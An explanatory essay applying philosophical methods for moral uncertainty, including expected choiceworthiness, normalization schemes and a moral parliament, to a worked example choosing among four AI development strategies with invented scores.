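# Moral uncertainty methods for choosing AI strategy across rival standards of success

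## The choice, the four standards and a worked example

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. Philosophers have developed several methods for choosing well under it, and the arrival of advanced AI is a hard case for testing them. Governments, companies and researchers are deciding how fast to develop systems that could exceed human abilities in most kinds of work, who should control the development, and which steps to put off. People who want the transition to advanced AI to go well disagree about what that means. Some judge it by whether humanity survives, others by how good the future will be, by who gets the gains and who bears the risks, or by whether the decision-makers had any right to decide.

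Four broad strategies illustrate the disagreement. Under continued competition, companies and states keep racing one another, limited only by their own policies and national law. In a verified multi-year pause, governments agree to stop building more capable systems for several years and inspect one another to check compliance. A single centralized project puts all work on the most capable systems in one organisation, run by a state or a coalition of states. In a staged regime, development proceeds in steps, with short pauses triggered by agreed conditions, under shared oversight whose rules the members can revise.

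### Moral and factual disagreement

Much of the argument over these strategies concerns facts. Two officials may both care above all about human survival and still disagree about a pause because one expects other states to cheat and the other does not. Better evidence about inspections could settle that. But even if they agreed on everything a pause would do, including how much it would lower the chance of catastrophe and how many people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI-assisted medicine could have cured, they might still disagree about whether to pause. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement, because it comes from weighing those people against future generations differently.

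MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) illustrate the problem in *Moral Uncertainty* with a carbon tax. The members of a government know that the tax would leave people alive today worse off and people in the future better off, but they don't know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. Ethicists will not resolve that question soon, and the government still has to decide whether to impose the tax. It therefore needs a method that takes moral uncertainty as an input, much as an insurer uses the chance of fire without knowing which houses will burn.

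An agent's credence in a moral standard is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent assigns to the standard being correct. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, as measured by one particular standard. MacAskill and colleagues ask which option a rational and morally conscientious agent with those credences would prefer. They do not require the credences to be precise, and they count single moral considerations as "theories", along with complete systems such as utilitarianism. Including single considerations matters for AI strategy, where hardly anyone starts with a complete system.

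A credence of 0.40 in the survival standard means that one decision-maker, after hearing the arguments, places 40% of her confidence in it, not that 40% of the public hold it. A committee could agree to use such numbers as weights for its members' views, but that would be a political decision and would need its own defence.

### The four standards

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, systematically list what to want from policy if machines come to far exceed human cognitive abilities. They ask whether, whatever weight someone gives a value today, the special circumstances of superintelligence are a reason to give it more or less. They do not argue for any one moral standard. They group the resulting desiderata under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

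These headings only partly match the four standards of success. Survival comes under efficiency, which covers protecting the pie as well as enlarging it. Efficiency includes AI safety and what Bostrom and colleagues call conditional stabilization. This means that somebody can take drastic measures in time if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. Much of flourishing also comes under efficiency, because one aim of efficiency is for life originating on Earth to eventually reach its full potential. Fairness comes under allocation. The population heading covers the mistreatment of digital minds and the possible explosive growth in their numbers, and it has no standard of its own below. Someone who thinks digital minds matter a great deal could count them under flourishing or add a fifth standard.

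The survival standard measures success by whether humanity avoids extinction and permanent loss of control over its future. The flourishing standard measures it by whether humanity reaches a very good future. The philosopher William MacAskill drew the contrast in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He worries that a future can look splendid and still fall far short. Medieval Europeans imagined a land of plenty called Cockaigne. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his Forethought summary of the series, points out that a medieval peasant would probably mistake today's rich countries for Cockaigne, yet these countries are still very far from perfect.

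The fairness standard concerns how benefits and risks fall on different people. One version holds that people exposed to the risk should share in the benefits if things turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still shares the danger from it. Another version gives priority to those who are worst off now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which deliberately considers only the interests of people already alive, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than the comfortable do. The worked example gives priority to the worst off among people now alive, because this version conflicts most sharply with delay.

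Under the process standard, success depends on whether legitimate and accountable people and institutions make the decisions. Bostrom and colleagues discuss legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability, and they worry that AI might undermine them. Consent, for example, means little if a machine can talk almost anyone into almost anything. Yet the desiderata they list under process are wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and adaptability, which are closer to competence than to legitimacy. They do mention the idea that the process standard needs, which is that some people value participation for its own sake, whether or not it leads to better decisions.

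### Survival times flourishing

Survival and flourishing do not have to be rivals. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essay series, treats them as two factors of a single quantity:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of getting through this century without an event that locks in a future of almost no value. Human extinction would normally be such an event, as would a takeover by an AI system that went on to create nothing worthwhile. F is the expected value of the future if humanity gets through, as a share of the best feasible future. The supplement defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution over how good the future will be, and "almost no value" as within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

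Forethought suggests, for illustration, an S of 80% and an F of 10%. The future is then worth 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8% as much as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% without reducing the risk would give the same gain, since 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10. MacAskill treats calculations like this as a reason to work on flourishing at least as hard as on survival, though he grants that the argument fails for anyone who thinks doom is very likely.

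The calculation assumes that S and F vary independently, and the supplement gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The average risk is still 20% and the average F is still 10%. But most of the preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, where F is low, so removing all the risk gains about 0.4 points instead of 2. Whether the real world resembles this model is an empirical question.

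Two people who accept the product S × F can therefore disagree about the numbers without disagreeing morally. They treat survival and flourishing as factors in a single standard, as length and width are factors in area. Standards become rivals when people disagree about what counts. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which two such standards lead to different choices. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from this source from 1% to 0%. Civilisation would then be more uniform and more authoritarian, and worth 5% less at every future time. If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 1, refusing gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and accepting gives 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Anyone who maximises S × F will refuse, while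 anyone whose sole aim is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe will accept.

Even here, some of the disagreement may be factual. A person might accept the world government because they believe any surviving civilisation will eventually correct its faults, so the 5% loss could not last. Evidence about how long institutions and values persist would bear on that belief. But another person might hold that letting humanity end is a wrong of a different order from leaving it with a worse future. She would not change her mind on learning that the loss was permanent, because her standard differs from MacAskill's. Fairness and process are even further from the product, since MacAskill limits the series to what is best for the long-term future and sets aside other moral reasons.

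### The worked example

The table compares the four strategies under the four standards. The top of each column shows a decision-maker's credence in that standard. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Option | Survival (credence 0.40) | Flourishing (0.30) | Fairness (0.15) | Process (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued competition | 0 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| Verified multi-year pause | 85 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
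| Single centralized project | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Staged regime | 50 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

Each score measures an option's choiceworthiness on one standard's own scale, where 0 marks the worst of the four options by that standard and 100 the best. A 0 for survival therefore does not mean certain extinction. The pause's 85 for survival means that moving from competition to a pause achieves 85% of what moving from competition to a single project would. The scores alone don't allow comparisons across columns. A step from 0 to 100 on fairness might matter far less than the same step on survival, or far more, so adding scores together requires a justification for how the standards are weighed against each other.

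A different option ranks first on each of the four standards, and no option is at least as good as another on every standard. The decision-maker therefore cannot rule out any option by appealing to agreement between the standards. If one option had ranked last on all four, she could have dropped it whatever her credences.

Competition scores 0 on survival because developers race to be first. Bostrom and colleagues expect such developers to spend less on safety research, resist delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make their systems slower or more expensive. A single project gets 100 because it ends the race and leaves one actor able to step in if a dangerous technology spreads. The pause gives researchers years to work on safety, but the same rivals may resume the race when it ends, so it gets 85. The staged regime gets 50 because several developers remain and survival depends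 on the overseers acting in time.

The single project's score of 100 is open to serious dispute. A lone project has no competitor to notice its mistakes, and states left outside might go to war to stop it. Many writers, including Forethought, count a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. In this report, tyranny counts against survival only if it means humanity permanently loses control; otherwise it counts under flourishing. A reader who draws the line elsewhere might well score the pause above the single project. She might also lower the pause's score, since Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

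On flourishing, the pause scores highest, at 100, because it gives humanity time to think before anything becomes irreversible. Forethought lists postponing advanced AI for this purpose among the ways to improve the long-term future. The single project gets 0 because whoever runs it could fix one set of values in place for a very long time. Competition gets 40, which is a guess. It preserves many centres of power but leaves little room for reflection, and a country that protects the welfare of digital workers may lose business to one that does not. The staged regime gets 50 because its delays are shorter than the pause, but people can later change its rules.

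That 50 looks low to anyone persuaded by MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a society that has not settled on an ideal future but is well placed to reach one. Such a society has very little existential risk, room for many moral points of view, and thoughtful procedures for major decisions. Shared, revisable oversight seems closer to this than a pause does, because a pause by itself does not change who decides after it ends.

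The fairness scores depend on the choice to give priority to the worst-off people alive today. Competition scores 100, on the assumption that it brings new medicine and cheaper goods soonest. A multi-year pause scores 0 because the people who die waiting are disproportionately the old and the sick. The staged regime scores 70 because it would delay these benefits by months rather than years. The single project scores 20 because, although work could continue, the project would take time to set up and its owners would decide who benefits.

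The 100 for competition is probably the easiest score to dispute. Early invention does the poor little good if they cannot afford the results, and a race that ends in catastrophe kills the worst off along with everyone else. Bostrom does not recommend a race either. For many settings of his timing model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is closer to the staged regime. Under the other version of fairness, where everyone exposed to the risk must share in the gains, competition could easily score lowest, since it does not require the winners to share.

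On the process standard, the staged regime scores 100 because its oversight is shared and its members can change its rules. A pause scores 60. It needs the agreement of governments, which counts in its favor, but a few powerful states might impose its terms on the rest, and the people affected would have little say for years at a stretch. Competition scores 30 because private firms expose people to risks they never agreed to, though courts and legislatures have some control over the firms. The single project comes last because it concentrates decisions in one body with few outside checks. That ranking seems wrong if the project is founded by treaty and every member state's parliament votes on it, since it would then be more legitimate than a market race.

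The process column also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that its standard can measure how much better one option is than another. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish moral theories that do this from theories that only rank options. The scores of 30, 60 and 100 imply that moving from competition to a pause is worth three quarters as much as moving from a pause to the staged regime. A person who cares about legitimacy may be quite sure that the staged regime is better than the pause and that the pause is better than competition, yet find that claim meaningless.

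## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

### Two simpler rules

The simplest way to choose between rival standards is to act on the one with the most credence and ignore the rest, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman later defended a refined version. In the worked example, the decision-maker's favourite standard is survival, with a credence of 0.40, so she would choose the single centralized project.

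Under a related rule, called "my favourite option", she chooses the option most likely to be right. Each of the four options comes first on one standard, so the single project has a 0.40 chance of being right, the pause 0.30, and competition and the staged regime 0.15 each. She would again choose the single project.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), MacAskill and Ord reject both rules. They point out that what my favourite theory recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the decision-maker realises that she has been treating two survival standards as one. Under the first, only extinction counts as failure, and under the second, a permanent loss of control does too. She gives each a credence of 0.20, and both still rank the single project first. Flourishing, at 0.30, is now her favourite standard, so the rule tells her to choose the pause, although she has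 learned nothing that bears on the choice.

Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories are versions of the same theory only if one is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Ord reply that real people would then have almost no credence in any theory. In their example, Tracy is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 variants. Her remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, which therefore becomes her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when she is 98% sure that doing so is wrong. The fairness standard in the worked example is also prioritarian and would split into variants in the same way.

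My favourite option doesn't have this problem, because the two survival variants still add up to 0.40 in favour of the single project. But the method can fail when choices arrive in pairs. Suppose the decision-maker has chosen the pause, and a minister offers her the single project instead. The single project is better on survival and fairness, so it has a 0.55 chance of being the better option, and she switches. Then the staged regime becomes available. It beats the single project on flourishing, fairness and process, which have a combined credence of 0.60, so she switches again. Finally, someone offers her a pause with sloppier inspections, which is slightly worse than the original pause on every standard. It still beats the staged regime on survival and flourishing, which have a combined credence of 0.70, so she takes it. She is now certain that her final choice is worse than her original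 one.

MacAskill and Ord use a sequence like this, known as a money pump, to argue against the rule. The objection may not be decisive. When their own methods face a similar objection, MacAskill and colleagues call such arguments "of dubious cogency" and cite Arif Ahmed's work on agents with circular preferences.

Both rules also ignore how much is at stake, which is harder to excuse. The single project beats the pause by only 15 points on survival but loses by 100 on flourishing and 60 on process.

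### The formula and its verdict

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes account of both the credences and the size of the differences. For each option A, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each standard by the credence in that standard and adds up the products:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first standard, CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that standard, and so on for all n standards. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. The invented scores and credences in the worked example give the following products.

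| Option | Survival | Flourishing | Fairness | Process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued competition | 0 | 12 | 15 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Verified multi-year pause | 34 | 30 | 0 | 9 | 73 |
| Single centralized project | 40 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Staged regime | 20 | 15 | 10.5 | 15 | 60.5 |

The pause ranks first, 12.5 points ahead of the staged regime, although fairness adds nothing to its total. Its lead holds under fairly large changes in the scores. For the staged regime to overtake it, the pause's survival score would have to fall from 85 to below 54, or the staged regime's flourishing score would have to rise from 50 to about 92. The staged regime loses despite scoring at least 50 on every standard, and results like this are one reason some philosophers prefer a moral parliament.

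### The case for MEC

Much of the intuitive support for MEC comes from Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a safe second-best option beats two gambles. Susan, a doctor, has a patient with one of two conditions, which she thinks are equally likely. One drug cures the first condition but kills anyone with the second, and another does the reverse. A third drug almost completely cures both. Susan should clearly prescribe the third drug, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better for him.

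MacAskill and Ord then turn to moral uncertainty. Susan now has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets everything, her welfare will be 50 and Charlotte will die. If Charlotte gets everything, her welfare will be 100 and Anne will die. If they share it, each will have 49. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's. Sharing is slightly wrong on both views, since it scores 49 against a best of 50 on the first and 98 against a best of 100 on the second, so my favourite theory and my favourite option both rule it out. But its expected choiceworthiness is 73.5, while giving everything to either patient scores 50.

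The same thing can happen in AI strategy. Suppose a decision-maker has a credence of 0.60 in survival, 0.40 in process and zero in the other two standards. The pause has an expected choiceworthiness of 75, against 70 for the staged regime and 60 for the single project. Under MEC she would choose the pause, even though she is certain it is not the best option, because it is not the best on either survival or process.

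Jackson cases show that stakes matter, but they don't establish that we should maximize expected choiceworthiness, since other rules that are sensitive to stakes would also have Susan share the medicine. To support this rule, MacAskill and Ord rely on an analogy with factual uncertainty. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, set out the argument in two premises. The first is that we should handle moral uncertainty as we handle factual uncertainty, and the second is that the right way to handle factual uncertainty is to maximize expected value.

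In support of the first premise, MacAskill and Ord note that nobody uses one decision theory for biology and another for everything else, so it would be odd to need a special one for morality. We can assign probabilities to moral claims, though a critic might object that this makes no sense because moral truths are necessary truths. The digits of π are necessary too, and someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7.

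They also describe Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she lacks facts about chickens' minds or is unsure what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different methods, she might have to do a lot of work to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat. An official who worries that a pause would harm the sick could likewise be unable to tell whether she is unsure about the medical forecasts or about how much the delay matters morally.

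MacAskill and Ord don't insist on the second premise. Lara Buchak has defended a theory of factual uncertainty that allows for risk aversion, and they accept that if she is right, MEC should change to match. This could change the verdict in the example. Buchak's theory starts from an option's worst possible score and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the pause scores 57 and the staged regime 52.5. If it cubes the probability, which means more risk aversion, the pause scores 46 and the staged regime 51. Greater risk aversion favors the staged regime because it scores at least 50 whichever standard is correct, while the pause scores 0 if fairness is correct.

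Kaczmarek and Lloyd also object that MEC almost never leaves two options open, because it allows a choice only when the totals tie. Most people think some sacrifices are admirable but optional, such as losing one's legs to stop a trolley that would kill five strangers. MEC will almost always either require or forbid such a sacrifice, even for someone nearly certain that it is optional. The same would be true for a country that thought it could give up its lead in AI for the sake of others but did not have to. Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose measuring separately how far the reasons for an option require it and how far they merely justify it. MEC cannot represent that distinction, because it gives each option a single number on each standard.

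### The missing common scale

The total of 73 depends on treating a point in one column as worth as much as a point in any other. Yet even a standard that measures differences precisely has no natural unit. Survival scores of 0, 850, 1,000 and 500 would represent the same judgments about survival as 0, 85, 100 and 50, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But with the larger scores, MEC would give the single project 403 and the pause 379. Multiplying the original survival scores by any number above six would change the winner.

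Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem and distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which is that "choiceworthiness" may not mean the same thing in two theories. Brian Hedden has shown that a careless choice of unit can produce bad results. If someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and treats a unit of each as equal, MEC favours quadrupling the world's population even though this halves average happiness, unless she is almost certain that the average matters. Hedden argues that no other choice of unit solves the problem, because one theory or the other will still dominate, depending on the size of the population increase.

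### Comparing the stakes directly

Some comparisons between theories are easy. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries must give far more to the poor than ordinary morality requires, so giving matters more on his view than on the ordinary one. MacAskill and Ord explain that this comparison is possible because the two views agree about nearly everything else, such as the wrongness of theft, which gives them a common unit. The standards of survival and flourishing may be similar enough to compare in this way, at least for someone who treats both as factors in the value of the future.

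Standards with less in common may need a mixed view to connect them. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but who knows how he would trade them off if both did. He can use that rate to compare the view that only pleasure counts with the view that only achievement does. Likewise, a decision-maker might give some credence to a view on which survival and fairness both count. If, on that view, going from worst to best on fairness is worth three times as much as going from worst to best on survival, she should triple the fairness column. The staged regime would then score highest, with 81.5 against 73 for the pause.

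Often no single exchange rate between two theories' units works for every case. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which bears directly on the fairness standard. Suppose the utilitarian values a life by its length in years and the prioritarian by the square root of its length. Giving nine more years to someone aged 16 is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian, since √25 − √16 = 1. Giving nine more years to someone aged 64 is worth 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit must therefore equal 9 utilitarian units for the two views to agree about the younger person, but between 16 and 17 for them to agree about the older one.

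To make comparison possible, MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating prioritarianism as a family of theories that share a structure but differ in how high they set the stakes, and dividing one's credence among them. A decision-maker who thinks the fairness column is equally likely to deserve a weight of one or five would multiply it by three, the average. The drawback is that the highest figure affects the average most, so a theory can gain influence simply because its stakes are set higher.

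Makins avoids comparing value across theories by having the decision-maker ask "how much do I desire this option, supposing this theory is true?" instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Every answer measures the strength of one person's desires, so the answers share a scale. However, Makins means those desires to balance moral commitment against self-interest. That may suit someone deciding what to do with lottery winnings, one of his examples, but it is a strange basis for deciding how everyone else should live with AI.

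### Range and variance

If the standards have no real comparison, a decision-maker can still look for a neutral way to combine them. Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization, which treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. The scores in the worked example already have this form, since each column runs from 0 to 100, so the pause's score of 73 depends on Lockhart's proposal as well as on MEC.

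Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of best and worst was arbitrary, since one could as easily equate the gap between the best and average options across theories. MacAskill and colleagues think the proposal's aim of giving each theory "equal say" can answer this objection. Equal say means that a theory's influence on decisions should depend only on the credence in it. This aim makes sense only where there is no fact about which theory has more at stake. Someone who thinks that extinction matters more than unfairness should use that comparison instead.

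MacAskill and colleagues argue, however, that range normalization fails to give theories equal say, because it uses only the two extreme scores. Suppose an adviser adds a fifth option that nobody intends to choose, a covert seizure of power by the leaders of one company. It scores −900 on process and somewhere between 0 and 100 on the other standards. The process column now runs from −900 to 100, so rescaling it to a range of 0 to 100 shrinks every difference tenfold. The pause moves to 96 and the single project to 90. Process previously contributed 0.15 × 60 = 9 points to the pause's lead over the single project, and now contributes 0.15 × 6 = 0.9. The pause still wins, but the staged regime's lead over the single project falls from 17.5 points to 4. Had the credences been 0.45 in survival and 0.25 in flourishing, adding the fifth option would have moved the single project ahead of the staged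 regime.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed variance normalization instead. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it depends on every option, not just the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. To equalize it, one subtracts each column's mean from its scores and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that equal say requires this. The first is that a theory that scores every option the same has no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that case. The second uses the idea of voting power. With variance normalization, a small increase in credence in any theory improves the expected result by the same amount, measured by that theory's own standard.

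Variance normalization changes little in the worked example because the standard deviations of the four columns are close, between 35.6 and 39.6. The totals are 0.59 for the pause, 0.23 for the staged regime, −0.27 for the single project and −0.55 for competition, so the order is the same as before. A negative total means below average.

The covert seizure still causes a problem under variance normalization. If it counts as a full fifth option, the standard deviation of the process column rises from 37 to about 380, and differences on process shrink almost as much as they did under range normalization. A tool that MacAskill and colleagues introduced for a related problem helps. Splitting one option into two near-identical versions also changes the variance, so they give each option a "measure", its share of the space of possibilities, and the two versions divide a single share. If the seizure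 gets a share of 1%, the standard deviation rises only to about 101. Such shares make no difference to range normalization. But somebody has to set them, and the theory provides no way to do it.

Removing an option from the list can also cause problems. If other governments refuse to negotiate, the pause is no longer available and the columns need rescaling. Under range normalization, competition then scores 43.5 and the single project 40, reversing their original order. Normalizing over every conceivable option would avoid such reversals, but nobody can list them all. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to normalize over the available options, though they say they are not confident about this.

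The process standard may provide only a ranking of the options, in which case neither kind of normalization applies to it. For such standards, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory. An option's score on a standard is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and these scores are weighted by credence as usual. Applied to all four standards, the rule gives 1.0 for the pause, 0.5 for the staged regime, −0.3 for the single project and −1.2 for competition. The pause's win therefore doesn't depend on the exact sizes of the scores.

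### Whether moral uncertainty should count at all

Some philosophers reject decision rules for moral uncertainty altogether. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson hold that a person ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of her moral beliefs. Hedden also doubts that moral uncertainty should guide action as factual uncertainty does. On Harman and Weatherson's view, the decision-maker ought to back the single project if survival is the correct standard and the staged regime if process is, whatever her credence in each standard.

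Weatherson argues that a person who hedges between moral theories cares about rightness as such, which he considers a kind of moral fetishism, when a good person cares about things like helping the sick and keeping promises. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care about both. They also draw on Weatherson's concession that someone might reasonably avoid an act because it risks being cowardly or a case of free riding. An official could similarly refuse to back the single project because it might be a usurpation, without thinking about rightness in the abstract.

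Harman argues that uncertainty doesn't excuse someone from blame for believing that a wrong act is morally required, because she already fails to care enough about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that sincerity alone excuses nobody, and that Hitler would be to blame however certain he was. But they think nobody could fairly ask more of Susan, who has examined the facts and the arguments as well as she can and still doesn't know how much a chimpanzee matters. This is persuasive about Susan, but less so about an official who has never seriously considered the case for the worst off and gives fairness 0.15 out of habit.

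MacAskill and colleagues argue that there is a separate sense of "ought" for people who are morally uncertain. Sharing the medicine is wrong on both views that Susan takes seriously, yet she concludes, without revising her moral beliefs, that she ought to share it. If "ought" had only one sense, she would be contradicting herself. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine that she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self reporting what she will believe after long reflection. Buying it seems clearly sensible. But on either view the best option is to treat the right patient and keep the $5, so someone who considered only the true theory could not recommend buying the letter.

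A sceptic could accept that this second "ought" exists but say it is only a matter of consistency, with no moral importance. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a conscientious person would not run a serious risk of grave wrongdoing for a small gain, so someone who does falls short morally. The rest of their theory doesn't depend on whether this "ought" is moral, and they use the neutral word "appropriate" for it.

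### Uncertainty about the method

A person can also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. She may hesitate between MEC and my favourite theory, then over how to choose between them, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that the regress gets very far. A person might be uncertain at any given level, but it doesn't follow that anyone could be uncertain at every level at once, and people soon lose track of what the higher questions mean. MacAskill and colleagues suggest following the method at the lowest level where one is not uncertain. They admit that this gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level. They add that the problem is not special to morality, because anyone who believes in rational choice can doubt what makes a choice rational.

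In the worked example, range normalization, variance normalization and the Borda rule all favour the pause, so a decision-maker who is unsure only which of these to use doesn't need a further method for choosing among them. One who gives some credence to my favourite theory does, because it favours the single project. Suppose she gives it 0.40 and gives 0.30 each to the range and variance versions of MEC. Following the method she gives the most credence, she would choose the pause if she counts the two versions as one method, and the single project if she counts them as two.

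## The moral parliament: delegates, votes and trades

A moral parliament replaces MEC's weighted sum with an imagined negotiation. Each standard gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, worked on it with Toby Ord, and first published it in a January 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* He called it a metaphor and said he and Ord didn't think it was exactly correct. In his example, a person has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly vote for selfish actions, but the utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on other issues to win the one they cared about most. The person might then donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live for herself.

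Twelve years later Newberry and Ord (2021) turned the metaphor into a procedure in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

### The procedure

The parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. In the worked example, survival has 40 delegates, flourishing 30, and fairness and process 15 each. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options, or agree to back an option that several of them find acceptable. Each then casts one vote. The delegates always believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

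The delegates' false belief that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome matters most when one standard has a majority. Suppose survival has 55 seats and process has the other 45. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, the survival delegates would vote for the single project and have no reason to negotiate, and process would get its worst option. Under a lottery, if each side votes for its favorite, the single project has a 55% chance and the staged regime has a 45% chance. The survival delegates' expected score is then 0.55 × 100 + 0.45 × 50 = 77.5, and the process delegates' is 45. If everyone votes for the pause instead, survival gets 85 and process gets 60. Both sides prefer that, so the majority gives up its first choice. Because the final decision is actually made by plurality, the decision-maker never has to carry out an option with hardly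 any support just because it won a draw.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. The "my favourite theory" method picks the pie, while "my favourite option" picks the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly opposes. They are judging how the negotiations would probably go, since the example has no scores to calculate with.

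The method has some advantages over competing rules. Splitting survival into two variants with 20 delegates each doesn't change the outcome, because all 40 still vote the same way. Each delegate only has to know what her own standard would gain or lose from a deal, so no one has to compare a point of survival with a point of fairness.

### Running the parliament

In the worked example, whose numbers are all invented, if the delegates each vote for their favourite, the single project gets 40 votes, the pause 30, and continued competition and the staged regime 15 each. Without further negotiation, the single project would win.

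The survival and process delegates can do better by trading votes. Suppose 10 survival delegates switch from the single project to the pause, and in return 5 process delegates switch from the staged regime to the pause. Survival loses 15 points on each of its own 10 votes but gains 35 on each of the 5 process votes. Each vote is worth one percentage point of probability, so survival's net gain is −1.5 + 1.75 = 0.25 points. Process gains 4 points, 6 from the first switch minus 2 from the second. Flourishing, which takes no part in the trade, gains 12.5. Fairness loses 5.5 because the pause is its worst option.

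The same two sides can make this trade three times before the process delegates run out of votes. By then 30 survival delegates and 15 process delegates have switched their votes, and the pause has 75 votes. The parliament therefore reaches the same result as MEC. The staged regime loses because the process delegates, its only supporters, traded away their votes.

The fairness delegates could respond by offering to move their 15 votes from competition to the staged regime if the survival delegates refuse the deal with the process delegates. That offer would be worth 7.5 points to survival. The process delegates could not match it, because even moving all their votes to the pause and asking for nothing in return would be worth only 5.25 points. The table shows each standard's expected score under the lottery that the delegates believe in.

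| Standard | Opening votes | After the trades with process | After fairness's counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 73 | 73.75 | 80.5 |
| Flourishing | 43.5 | 81 | 45 |
| Fairness | 33.5 | 17 | 29 |
| Process | 37.5 | 49.5 | 48 |
| Most votes | Single project, 40 | Pause, 75 | Single project, 40 |

If the counter-offer succeeds and the talks stop, the pause and the staged regime have 30 votes each and the single project wins with 40. The process delegates expect a score of 48 but get 0. The delegates' belief in a lottery therefore gives a small group bargaining power, but it doesn't guarantee the group a tolerable result, and the outcome can depend on which deal the delegates strike last. Newberry and Ord don't specify when negotiations end or who may make offers to whom, and they describe the parliament as a family of possible solutions.

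### Cycles

Without negotiation, voting on two options at a time produces no stable winner. The single project beats the pause by 55 to 45, the pause beats the staged regime by 70 to 30, and the staged regime beats the single project by 60 to 40. These are the same majorities that exposed my favourite option to a money pump. Newberry and Ord show that this pattern, known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox, can arise in a parliament when three theories each have a third of the delegates.

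The order of votes can therefore decide the outcome. If the parliament first compares the single project with the pause and then puts the winner against the staged regime, the staged regime wins. If it starts with the pause and the staged regime, the single project wins. If it starts with the staged regime and the single project, the pause wins. The option introduced last wins each time, so an official who sets the agenda can choose the AI strategy without changing anyone's moral credences.

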